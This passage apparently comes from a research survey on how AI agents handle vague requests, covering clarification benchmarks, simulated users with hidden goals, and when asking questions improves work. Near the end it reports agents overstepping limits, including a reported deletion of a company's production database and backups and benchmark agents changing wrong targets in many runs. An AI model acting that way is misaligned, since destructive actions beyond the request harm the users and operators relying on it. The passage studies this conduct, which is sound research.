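Comparing programs raises the same problem. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes that no general procedure can establish whether two programs always behave alike, so researchers compare them on a limited set of inputs. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) describes a method that keeps generating new inputs and splits a group of programs whenever two of them give different outputs, so a longer search may find more groups. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also accounts for how far apart the groups are, so a small difference can count less than a large one.

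*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a question is ambiguous only if it has two valid answers that can't both be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer could be Tbilisi or Atlanta. "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. Under this rule, 206 of Min and colleagues' questions are unambiguous, although earlier methods had flagged them as ambiguous.

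The rule suits factual questions better than open-ended work. Lee and colleagues count "How should I organize my desk?" as unambiguous because the user could follow several pieces of advice. A memo and a thematic report on the same interviews needn't contradict each other, but the directors can use only one. A better test for such work is whether the user would accept one result in place of the other.

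### Finding the questions that change the result

Most differences between two summaries wouldn't affect whether the manager accepts them. In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, the lists of follow-up questions had nine items on average. Nine independent yes-or-no choices produce 2⁹ = 512 combinations. For a summary of the interviews, the nine choices might be whether to recommend a decision, whether to quote customers, and seven smaller matters such as whether to number the headings. If only the recommendation and the quotations could change the manager's verdict, the 512 versions fall into four groups of 128, and the AI system can settle the other seven choices either way.

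The choices are also rarely independent. If the manager says that the directors are coming, she has probably settled the length, the recommendation and the number of quotations at once. A question's value therefore depends on how many possibilities its answer would rule out. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that it also depends on how much of the work the agent has already done.

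To find the details that matter, Pu and colleagues start with a complete request and have a language model give each detail two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is whether the task would fail without the detail, and guessability is whether an agent could infer it from context. They combine the scores as follows:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The scores below are invented for the interviews.

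| Missing detail | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will be at the meeting | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the report may name customers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether to number the headings | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

These scores are only a model's estimates, so Pu and colleagues also remove the details and run agents to see what happens. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, and uses the results to train a model to ask better questions. Both methods can be used only when the missing details are already known, whereas with an ordinary request someone first has to notice that a detail is missing.

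A model can suggest questions, but many of them may not matter. Jia and colleagues used an existing method to generate five questions about the vowel task, and four of them didn't lead to a different interpretation. Even misreading a task doesn't always change the outcome. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) studied tasks that one language model sends to another. The receiving model still passed the answer check in 32 per cent of the cases where it had misread the task. On five of the six datasets, its failure rate after a misreading was within five percentage points of its rate after a correct reading. Some of the misreadings may have been harmless, but some answers may also have passed by luck.

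### When every attempt makes the same guess

Suppose all 20 attempts at the interview summary are thematic reports, perhaps because most interview summaries in the model's training data were. The entropy is zero and the effective number of readings is 1, but the manager's request is as ambiguous as before.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that when a model writes several programs for the same task, they often all behave the same way and are wrong. One task asked for the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. The researchers also used altered versions of 378 short programming tasks and sampled ten programs for each. The table shows how often all ten of GPT-4.1 mini's programs behaved the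 same way and were wrong.

| Version of the task | All ten programs alike and wrong, % of tasks |
|---|---|
| Original | 11 |
| Ambiguous | 23 |
| Missing requirements | 32 |
| Contradictory requirements | 50 |

A system that asks questions only when its attempts differ would not have asked about these tasks. "Wrong" here means that the programs failed tests written for one intended reading, so a program could fail by following another reasonable one. Some programs may also have failed because the task was difficult. On a set of competition problems, up to 32 per cent of the original tasks produced matching wrong programs, and making the descriptions less complete hardly changed the rate.

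More sampling helps only up to a point. If n attempts all agree, the chance that the next one will differ is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 26 per cent after ten attempts and 14 per cent after 20. Richter and Papadakis estimate that getting it below 1 per cent takes 300 attempts per task, which would cost about a dollar for short programs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Long reports would cost far more. The limit applies only to readings that the model sometimes produces. If the model never writes a memo for the directors, for example, more attempts will not reveal that reading.

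*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) recommends treating large differences between programs as a sign that the requirements need clarifying. Incomplete or unclear descriptions made Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs 2.8 times as inconsistent on average. But a lack of variation is weak evidence that a request is clear. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), data-science agents often chose a default silently, especially when the request didn't specify how to measure success, because they could finish the task anyway.

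Comparing different models may reveal more readings. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini usually interpreted ambiguous social situations confidently, but their interpretations sometimes conflicted. However, models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may share a default guess. If three models all write a thematic report about the meeting, their agreement shouldn't be counted as three independent judgments.

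### Comparing a model's readings with people's

People can check whether a model has missed a reading. The manager could show her original request to ten colleagues separately and ask each what they would produce and for whom. They shouldn't see the model's attempts first, because a ready-made list could stop them from thinking of other possibilities. If one person in five would think of a particular reading, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will. She could then mix their readings with the model's and ask a second group which ones are reasonable, without saying where each came from. This would show which reasonable readings the model missed and which of its readings people reject.

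Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, made a similar comparison using ambiguous questions about databases, such as "Return the rating of each hotel", where "rating" could mean stars, guest reviews or both. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to list every meaning of about 1,000 human-written questions, and compared its lists with the reference readings supplied with the questions. The model found at least one valid reading for 81.9 per cent of the questions, but every valid reading for only 16.9 per cent. A second model trained to add missing readings raised these figures to 84.4 and 18.8 per cent.

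These figures may understate how many readings the model found. The researchers turned each reading into a database query and compared the results, so a faulty query could make a correct reading count as missing. Larger and newer models may also do better. But the gap between finding one reading and finding them all is large, and a test of whether the model's readings were sensible would not detect it. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), for instance, people judged that about 90 per cent of a model's readings fitted the accompanying answers, but this figure does not measure how many readings the model left out.

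*LiTEx* (2025) proposes a way to measure what people and models leave out when they explain their labels. It maps the explanations in two dimensions by meaning and counts how many of the human ones fall inside an outline drawn around the model's. This could overstate coverage, because an outline around widely spaced points can enclose a human explanation that resembles none of the model's.

The share of people who choose each reading also matters. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), 51 people sorted 30 prompts into three types of meaning, and the researchers compared language models with the results. Everyone agreed on the clearest prompt, but only 43 per cent chose the most popular type for the least clear one. If a model gave the same reading of the least clear prompt 20 times in a row, comparing its answers with people's would show that it was defaulting to one guess, which could not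 be seen from the model's own entropy.

The result also depends on whom the manager asks. If all ten are colleagues who prepare papers for the directors, they may assume that Thursday's meeting is for the directors, so she should include some people from the research team.

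## Can a simulated user with a hidden goal serve as the answer key?

Judges don't have to guess the user's intent if a researcher writes it down before the test starts. The researcher describes in full what an imaginary user wants, then gives the tested AI system only a vague version of the request. A second language model plays the user and answers the system's questions from the full description. The researcher then scores the finished work against that description, which serves as the answer key.

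Suppose a researcher builds such a test from the 40 interviews. Her complete request is to write a one-page memo for Thursday's directors' meeting, recommend whether to keep the feature, and not name any customers. She removes four details, leaving "Summarise these 40 customer interviews for Thursday's meeting", and gives the simulated user a list of what she removed.

| Hidden detail | A question that would reveal it | Reply |
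|---|---|---|
| Audience | Who will be at the meeting? | The directors |
| Length | How long should the summary be? | One page |
| Recommendation | Should it recommend anything? | Yes, whether to keep the feature |
| Names | May it name customers? | No |

The AI system first asks who will be at the meeting and learns that it is for the directors. It then asks how long the summary should be and whether to recommend anything, which reveals two more details. Next it asks whether to group the complaints by region. That isn't one of the hidden requirements, so the simulated user says it has no preference. The system writes a one-page memo with a recommendation and quotes two customers by name. The memo meets three of the four hidden requirements but breaks the fourth by naming customers, which the system never asked about.

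Everyone who scores this memo has the same description of what the manager wanted. They can still disagree about the memo or how to apply the description, but no longer about which meeting she had in mind.

### Three versions of the design

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VagueBench from real requests to a commercial AI assistant. They began with over 100,000 requests and kept the 4,930 that were complete enough to stand alone. Language models labelled the goals and details in each request and then removed them in two stages. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" first lost its goal and became "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The vaguest version was "Help me work on this article".

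*π-BENCH* (2026) tests agents on longer office work. Five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, each bring the agent 20 tasks, which experts based on their own work routines. Some hidden preferences carry over between tasks, so an agent that learned how the user names files in one session can name them the same way in a later session without asking.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a simulated iPhone belonging to a fictional person called Jordan Avery. The agent can read a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done. If Jordan wants a table at "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the log, but it has to ask for the time and the number of guests. The benchmark labels each missing detail as one that the agent can infer or one that only Jordan knows.

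Simulated users also appear in LHAW, and a simulated non-expert in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*.

### Rules for releasing information

In all three benchmarks, the simulated user answers when the system asks about a hidden detail. Their rules differ for cases where the system asks about something else or asks nothing.

| Situation | VagueBench | π-BENCH | iPrefBench |
|---|---|---|---|
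| The question targets a hidden detail | Gives the detail | Gives the detail | Gives the detail |
| The question is about something else | Gives a stock reply, such as "you decide for me" | Volunteers one missing detail | Answers from Jordan's profile or says there is no answer |
| The system asks nothing | Volunteers nothing | Volunteers one missing detail | Volunteers nothing |
| The session ends when | The system answers, has found every detail or has used ten turns | Every hidden detail has been met or revealed, and the agent has given its final response | The agent stops or has taken 50 steps |

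VagueBench has the strictest rules. When a system asks a broad question, the simulated user reveals only the detail the question precisely matches, even if it comes close to others. If one question clearly covers two details, the simulated user gives both, so the system doesn't lose marks for combining questions. The system gets no credit for asking about the same detail twice.

In *π-BENCH*, a model checks each of the agent's messages in two steps. It first marks any hidden requirements the agent has met without being told as completed. It then looks for a question aimed at one of the remaining requirements, and a generic "Anything else?" doesn't count. If there is no such question, the simulated user volunteers one requirement relevant at that stage. The agent's proactivity score is the share of requirements it met or asked about before the user had to supply them.

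These rules would change how the interview example ends. In *π-BENCH*, the question about regions would prompt the simulated user to mention that the memo mustn't name customers. The agent would score 75 per cent for proactivity, but its memo could still be entirely right. Under the other two sets of rules, nobody mentions that requirement, and the finished memo breaks it.

iPrefBench would also check whether the questions were worth asking. Its recall is the share of details known only to the user that the agent asks for, which is three out of four here. Its precision is the share of the agent's requests that reveal a new detail of this kind. The system made four requests in its three messages, and the one about regions revealed nothing, so precision is also 75 per cent. An agent that asked the manager about everything would have perfect recall and low precision.

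### Keeping the user separate from the grader

A simulated user that both answers questions and decides whether the work is good could approve whatever it receives. *π-BENCH* therefore gives the final grading to a separate process. The simulated user decides which hidden requirements the agent handled on its own, which determines the proactivity score. To score completeness, graders check the session and the files against a list that experts wrote for each task. A language model checks 510 of the 678 items on these lists, and fixed programs check the other 168. For a shopping task, a program looks up the order and checks that it contains two of the right product, whatever the agent told the user.

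The two scores can differ a lot. Kimi K2.5 completed 61.6 per cent of the checklist but dealt with only 43.1 per cent of the hidden requirements by itself. It often did the work adequately once the user had supplied what was missing. A benchmark that graded only the finished files would not mark it down for needing that help.

Only the roles are separate, because GPT-5.4 both plays the user and grades the items that need a language model. It is also one of the nine tested models and had the highest proactivity score. It led Claude Opus 4.6 by only 1.5 percentage points, about as much as the scores varied between runs, so even a slight bias toward its own way of asking could decide first place.

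### Scores and human checks

| | VagueBench | π-BENCH | iPrefBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 250 complete requests and 500 vague versions | 100 tasks with 524 hidden requirements | 130 tasks |
| Models tested | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Model that plays the user | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Finding what is missing | Asked a question on 0.8–10.8% of vague requests | Met or asked about 43.1–67.0% of hidden requirements | Asked for 10.6–44.2% of the details only the user knew |
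| Finished work | Coverage of 0.35–0.60 | 52.1–67.6% of checklist items met | 26.2–47.7% of tasks fully correct |

Coverage in VagueBench runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an answer omits a requirement or adds an assumption that the full request doesn't support. The three sets of scores measure different things, so they can't show which benchmark is hardest.

People who checked the grading mostly agreed with it. In iPrefBench, human labels matched the LLM judge's on 95.7 per cent of criteria in 100 sampled sessions. For *π-BENCH*, three experts reviewed 120 sessions and disagreed with 2.7 per cent of the checklist grades and 1.5 per cent of the decisions about hidden requirements. Agreement was much higher than among people choosing the better of two chatbot responses, even when Malaviya and colleagues gave them a description of the user. Fixing the intent in advance probably helps, but the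 tasks are also easier to grade, since a question such as whether a booking is for four people has a clear answer. The *π-BENCH* experts were also reviewing existing grades, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

For VagueBench, two graduate students judged whether the system should have asked a question in response to each of 100 vague requests. They said yes for at least 96 per cent of the less vague requests and for all of the vaguest. However, they saw the complete version beside each vague one, so they knew what was missing. The less vague versions still contained 77 per cent of the original information on average, and someone who saw only the request for five bullet points on the economic implications of an article might reasonably assume that the user wanted a summary. The students' answers show that the removed details mattered, but are weaker evidence that a sensible assistant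 would have noticed they were missing.

Only Ning and colleagues report a human check specifically of the simulated user's replies. They examined all 89 exchanges with four of the agents and found 86 replies acceptable. In two of the other three, the agent asked an unnecessary question and the simulated user improvised an answer. In the third, the simulated user volunteered the time of a reservation when the agent had asked only about the date, restaurant and party size. So the simulated user nearly always followed its instructions, but the check can't show that a real person would have given the same replies.

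### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared simulated users with the people they were meant to represent. They used 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps, games and designs. Six simulators replayed the sessions with new agents, starting each one from its original opening request.

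One user wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. In two replays, the same simulated user worked with different agents, and the image-generation tool failed for both. One agent drew the logo and banner in code and delivered both as image files. The other delivered only instructions that the user could paste into an image generator elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

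If the benchmark had used this user's approval as its score, the two agents would have received the same score on that requirement. A separate grader with a checklist would have noticed the missing files. The three benchmarks above score work against a written list, so overly generous approval distorts their scores less than it distorts the scores of tests that count satisfied replies.

Other failures affect what the agent learns during the session. One simulated user had instructions to insist on an 8K image but accepted a much smaller one. Another, playing someone who wanted an aiming aid for a video game, told the agent which line of code was wrong and how to fix it. The real user had only complained that it was "not updating". That simulator, which ran on a model called Terra, included code in its messages almost three and a half times as often as real users did, so an agent tested with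 it gets help that most people couldn't give.

Zhou and colleagues also used each simulator to rank nine agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, and compared each ranking with one based on about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent. The closest ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the real one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If there were no ties, that simulator put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. The simulator with the best overall score matched only 26 pairs. This level of agreement is enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but small differences between agents are hard to trust. The same language model labelled satisfaction in both the real and the simulated sessions, so any consistent mistakes it makes could make the rankings look more alike than they are.

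It is also hard to tell from existing measures whether a simulator is realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested such measures by introducing ten faults, such as giving the simulated user a different goal or telling it to approve broken work. The measures from each of three earlier studies detected only five or six faults. One study's measures almost always gave simulated users who approved broken work higher scores than normal ones. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they had designed them in response to the gaps they found, so the measures still need to be tested on faults the researchers didn't choose.

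There is less evidence from elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues cite *Lost in Simulation* as showing that agents' measured success rates can change when simulated users replace real ones. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, point out that standard simulators tend to be too cooperative. Their LLM judge classified 28 per cent of simulated airline customers' messages as missing the customer's intended purpose, far worse than the three faulty replies out of 89 in iPrefBench. The difference may be due to the models or how each study counted failures, but Jordan also has the easier job of only answering questions, while an airline customer has to keep a whole conversation going.

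### Correct by decree

Even a perfectly obedient simulated user can only express the intent that the researcher wrote down. If the real manager cares whether the complaints are grouped by region, the researcher's list is wrong, and so is the simulated user's reply of "no preference". With this method, the researcher, rather than the judge, guesses what the user wants. This is still useful because everyone can see the guess and apply it to every system in the same way.

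Ning and colleagues had to make some of their answers definite. When Jordan's log gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, reviewers changed the log until the preference was clear. For details that only Jordan knew, they chose values different from the app's default where they could, so that an agent wouldn't succeed just by accepting the default. This is a good way to find out whether an agent asked. But real people often want the default, so the benchmark probably overstates how often guessing without asking would disappoint someone.

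Rules against volunteering information have a similar effect. A real manager who received a twelve-page report would probably reply that the directors need one page, and the system could then shorten it. VagueBench ends the conversation at the first answer, so a system that guesses never gets this correction. The simulated user also gives systems that ask an immediate and accurate reply to every relevant question. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real users may answer only in part, change the subject or refuse to elaborate, and that the reported gains are therefore probably an upper limit.

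Those gains came from training Qwen3.5-27B to ask better questions, using the same kind of simulated user. The share of vague requests on which it asked a question rose from about 2 per cent to around 90 per cent, and it asked on only 5 per cent of complete requests. Its coverage rose from 0.49 to 0.64 on the less vague requests and from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest. On the ambiguous questions in *AmbigQA*, which it hadn't seen in training, it asked 16 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent. Some of the improvement carried over, but much of it was apparently specific to requests like those in VagueBench. Factual questions may also need clarifying less often, because a system can list several answers.

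Users who don't know what they want are the hardest case for a written answer key. VagueBench's simulated user has a stock reply of "I haven't decided yet", but uses it only for details that don't affect the score, and every detail that does affect the score has a definite answer. The requests came from people who had written out everything they needed, and the researchers then hid parts of them. Someone who types "Help me work on this article" may have left out the details because they hadn't thought about them.

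In one real session, a user wanted to start a YouTube channel but had no topic in mind. The user turned down the agent's first idea, then chose alternate history from its next suggestions. In the replay, the simulated user picked internet mysteries, which Zhou and colleagues count as a major departure from the original goal. But the opening request didn't mention either topic, and the agent in the replay had made its own suggestions. The real user might have chosen internet mysteries too if offered them. Requiring alternate history in the answer key would mean treating a choice made halfway through one conversation as the user's original goal.

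Researchers could measure how often this matters by asking people with real requests to write down what they want before they start. After working with an AI system, each person would say whether the result matches that description and, separately, whether they accept it. If the manager rejected a memo that met all her written requirements, or happily accepted one that broke several, her written intent would be the wrong answer key for her request.

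## Do agents ask about missing information, and does asking improve the work?

Most agents rarely ask about missing information unless their instructions encourage it, although their work usually improves when they ask and someone answers. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found this by testing separately whether agents notice that a request is incomplete, ask useful questions, and use the answers.

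### Turning complete issues into vague ones

They started with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports, or issues, from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Human reviewers had already confirmed that each issue contained enough information to solve it, and each comes with tests that a correct fix must pass. GPT-4o then summarised every issue, leaving out enough detail that a coding agent would understand the general problem but couldn't solve it. One summary describes a method that fails on a certain kind of input but doesn't name the method.

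Agents worked on the issues in three settings: with the full issue, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user they could question. This user knew the full issue and which files needed changing. The prompt in the third setting told agents that the user had hidden details and that they should ask for them, so this setting measures how much the answers help, not whether agents would have asked without being told to.

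All six models fixed significantly more issues with the simulated user's help than with the summary alone, with relative gains of up to 74 per cent, but none did as well as when given the full issue. With the user's help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its full-issue performance, compared with 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V2 and 54 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's figure means little in practice because the model fixed only about 5 per cent of issues even after asking.

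These gains may be larger than agents would get from asking about ordinary vague issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that vague issues written by people contained more error messages, code and other technical details than the study's summaries did. But some agents may have guessed missing details correctly because they had seen the projects during training, which would make asking look less useful than it is.

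The number of questions mattered less than their content. Qwen 3 Coder asked six on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but they obtained almost the same amount of new information. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Llama asked the fewest questions, and they were often general, such as whether there were any workarounds. Good answers didn't guarantee a fix. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained nearly identical amounts of information, but Sonnet fixed 39.6 per cent of issues and Haiku fixed 26.8 per cent. Even after the simulated user told it which files to change, Qwen often searched for them again.

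### Noticing that something is missing

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents notice missing information by randomly giving them either the full issue or the summary and making questions optional. They tried three instructions: a neutral one that told agents to ask if anything was unclear, a moderate one that told them to check carefully that they had all the key information, and a strong one that told them their success depended on having every relevant detail. Each cell below shows the percentage of vague issues on which the agent asked a question, followed by the percentage of complete issues on which it did.

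| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished vague issues from fully specified ones well. Llama asked about equally often on both, so its questions didn't show that it had noticed missing information. The wording of the instruction had a large effect. Changing a few sentences raised the share of vague issues on which Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions from 19 per cent to 91 per cent, while DeepSeek asked less as the encouragement grew stronger.

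The test counted only questions in an agent's first three turns. An agent that read the code first and asked later would count as missing the gap, even though reading first seems to lead to better questions. The vague issues were also easy to recognise because they were short summaries, while the others were long, detailed reports. A request that looks complete but lacks one important detail would be harder to spot. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), the only vague part is the word "organize". GPT-5 Coder asked whether it meant sorting the list, and in which order, while CodeLlama-70B sorted the items by ID in ascending order without asking.

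Newer models still don't ask most of the questions they need to ask. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 419 incomplete programming tasks, each with a list of the questions a programmer should ask. With a plain prompt that let them ask or write code, GPT-5.5 asked 15 per cent of the listed questions, Grok 4.5 asked 16 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32 per cent. The models ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one, but the untrained models in VagueBench also seldom asked questions.

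### Separating the search for gaps from the coding

A coding agent has to look for gaps in the request while planning and writing the fix. *Ask or Assume?* (2026), by Edwards and Schuster, divides this work between two agents, one that looks for missing information and one that writes the code. On a vague version of SWE-Bench Verified, this system fixed 69.4 per cent of issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 61.2 per cent for a single agent using the same model. Edwards and Schuster also report that the system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and that it closed the gap with agents that had complete instructions.

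Fang and colleagues tried this method on their own tasks, where it helped less. Averaged over four models, it raised the share of listed questions that agents asked from 19 to 24 per cent. However, the share of the agents' questions that were on the list fell from 42 to 33 per cent, so they also asked more unnecessary ones. The two studies measure different things, and a few well-chosen questions could still lead to many more fixes. But the result suggests that a second agent with the same model may overlook many of the same gaps as the first.

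Fang and colleagues' method, CONTRA, tests whether a question matters before asking it. A model first lists many possible questions and discards those that are irrelevant or already answered in the request. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers and three programs based on each answer. CONTRA then runs all six programs on the same inputs. It keeps a question only if, on at least one input, at least two of the three programs for one answer agree on an output and at least two for the other answer agree on a different output. Requiring agreement within each group makes it less likely that a bug in one program will be mistaken for a difference in meaning.

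Agents using this method asked only 38 per cent of the listed questions, and 45 per cent of the questions they asked were on the list. Both figures were the highest of the four methods tested. Some of the questions that weren't on the list may have been sensible ones its writers hadn't thought of. The method also depends on running programs and comparing their outputs. For the 40 interviews, an AI system could write one report for the directors and another for the research team, but a judge would have to decide whether the difference between them matters.

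*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a simpler approach and prompts the agent to rate its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. For example, an agent may know how to write a thematic report but not know whether the manager wants one.

### When an answer is worth most

Even a good question may come too late to help. To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing detail at a fixed point, rather than letting the agent decide whether to ask. The detail came in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The fixed points were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. In other runs, agents had full instructions from the start or never received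 the detail.

The experiment tested four models on 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW, for over 6,000 runs in total. The tasks come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which has short tasks that require software tools; SWE-Bench Pro, which has code repairs; and TheAgentCompany, which has work in a simulated office. In the table, a goal is what the agent should produce and an input is the data it should use. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

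| Benchmark and missing detail | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
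| TheAgentCompany, input | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should confirm the goal within the first 10 per cent of its work but can ask about inputs until about halfway. The value of clarifying the goal falls steeply only on MCP-Atlas, and that result rests on 18 combinations of task and model. The MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 per cent point was nearly always the first action. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal still helped a lot 90 per cent of the way through. Late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all beat no answer there, which contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

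This is probably because some answers overturn more finished work than others. If the AI system has already written eleven pages for the research team when it learns that the directors are coming, it has to start again. If it learns late that one of the 40 transcripts has a corrected version, it may need to change only a paragraph. This also fits with the Claude models' tendency to read the code before asking. The system can ask about the audience before it opens a transcript, but it can't know that one transcript has two versions until it has looked through the files.

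In a separate test, agents could choose when to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions on office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues say that no model asked at the best time. But these sessions all came from TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal didn't raise success at any point, so there is little evidence that asking earlier would have helped. GPT-5.2 asked earlier and more often than Claude but succeeded in 3 per cent of its sessions, compared with 11 per cent for Claude.

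### What agents do when they don't ask

In 2026 an agent working for PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's production database and backups, although the user had meant it to work only on a test copy. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* as the kind of failure their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, should detect. The benchmark has 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service, each based on a documented incident, software flaw or tool behaviour.

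Each request has 32 versions, 2,208 in total. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect only a contained area or a shared live system. The most precise version names the target in full, while the vaguest may use only "the old one" when several things fit. The correct action is the same across all versions of a request. After each run, a program compares the system before and after to check whether the agent changed the right thing and nothing else. Agents could act without asking for permission.

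Agents acted on the wrong target or did more than the task required in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and software. This kind of overstepping occurred in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs. How precisely the request identified the target made the most difference. When the request named the target fully, 68 per cent of actions were safe and 10 per cent hit a wrong target. With the vaguest references, 9 per cent were safe and 75 per cent hit a wrong target.

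Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 per cent when it could spread through a shared system. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent facing several old branches has an obvious question to ask, whereas a dangerous setting doesn't by itself point to any missing fact.

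The rates come from simplified systems with no one to approve commands, so they don't predict how often accidents happen at companies. But approval may not prevent many of these mistakes. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Approving a command is also different from clarifying an instruction. A user may approve a request to delete a branch without checking that it is the branch they meant.

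### The same model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it instructions and tools and carrying out its commands. Ji and colleagues ran two of their three models in two harnesses each. The table shows percentages of all runs. An agent "held back" if it did no more than analyse the task, make a plan or do a trial run.

| Model | Harness | Acted safely | Overstepped | Asked | Held back |
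|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-5.1-mini | OpenCode | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 25.7 |
| Codex-5.1-mini | Codex | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 10.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | OpenCode | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, so the harness explains much of its low rate in OpenCode. The model matters too. Within OpenCode, rates ranged from 1.7 to 38.3 per cent across models. An asking rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness with particular instructions. Comparing two companies' agents changes all three at once, so it can't show which one caused a difference in asking rates.

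Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes the difference by giving the model a dedicated tool for asking the user questions. They didn't test this, and harnesses also differ in their built-in instructions. Someone could test it by adding such a tool to OpenCode and leaving everything else unchanged.

Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in the Codex harness, but it overstepped in about 32 per cent of runs in both harnesses, and its share of safe actions was ten points lower in Codex. The extra questions therefore seem to have come in cases where it would otherwise have held back or acted correctly. Some of those correct actions may have been lucky guesses, and asking would have been better in those cases. Still, a higher asking rate alone doesn't show that an agent is more careful.

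For the same reason, these benchmark rates don't measure how often agents stop to ask in everyday use. That depends on the harness and settings people choose, and on how often their requests leave out something important.

### Rewarding questions for the information they bring

Developers can train a model to ask better questions if they can score each question. One such score is information gain, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the intent. If H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier to count readings, then:

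information gain = H before the question − expected H after the answer

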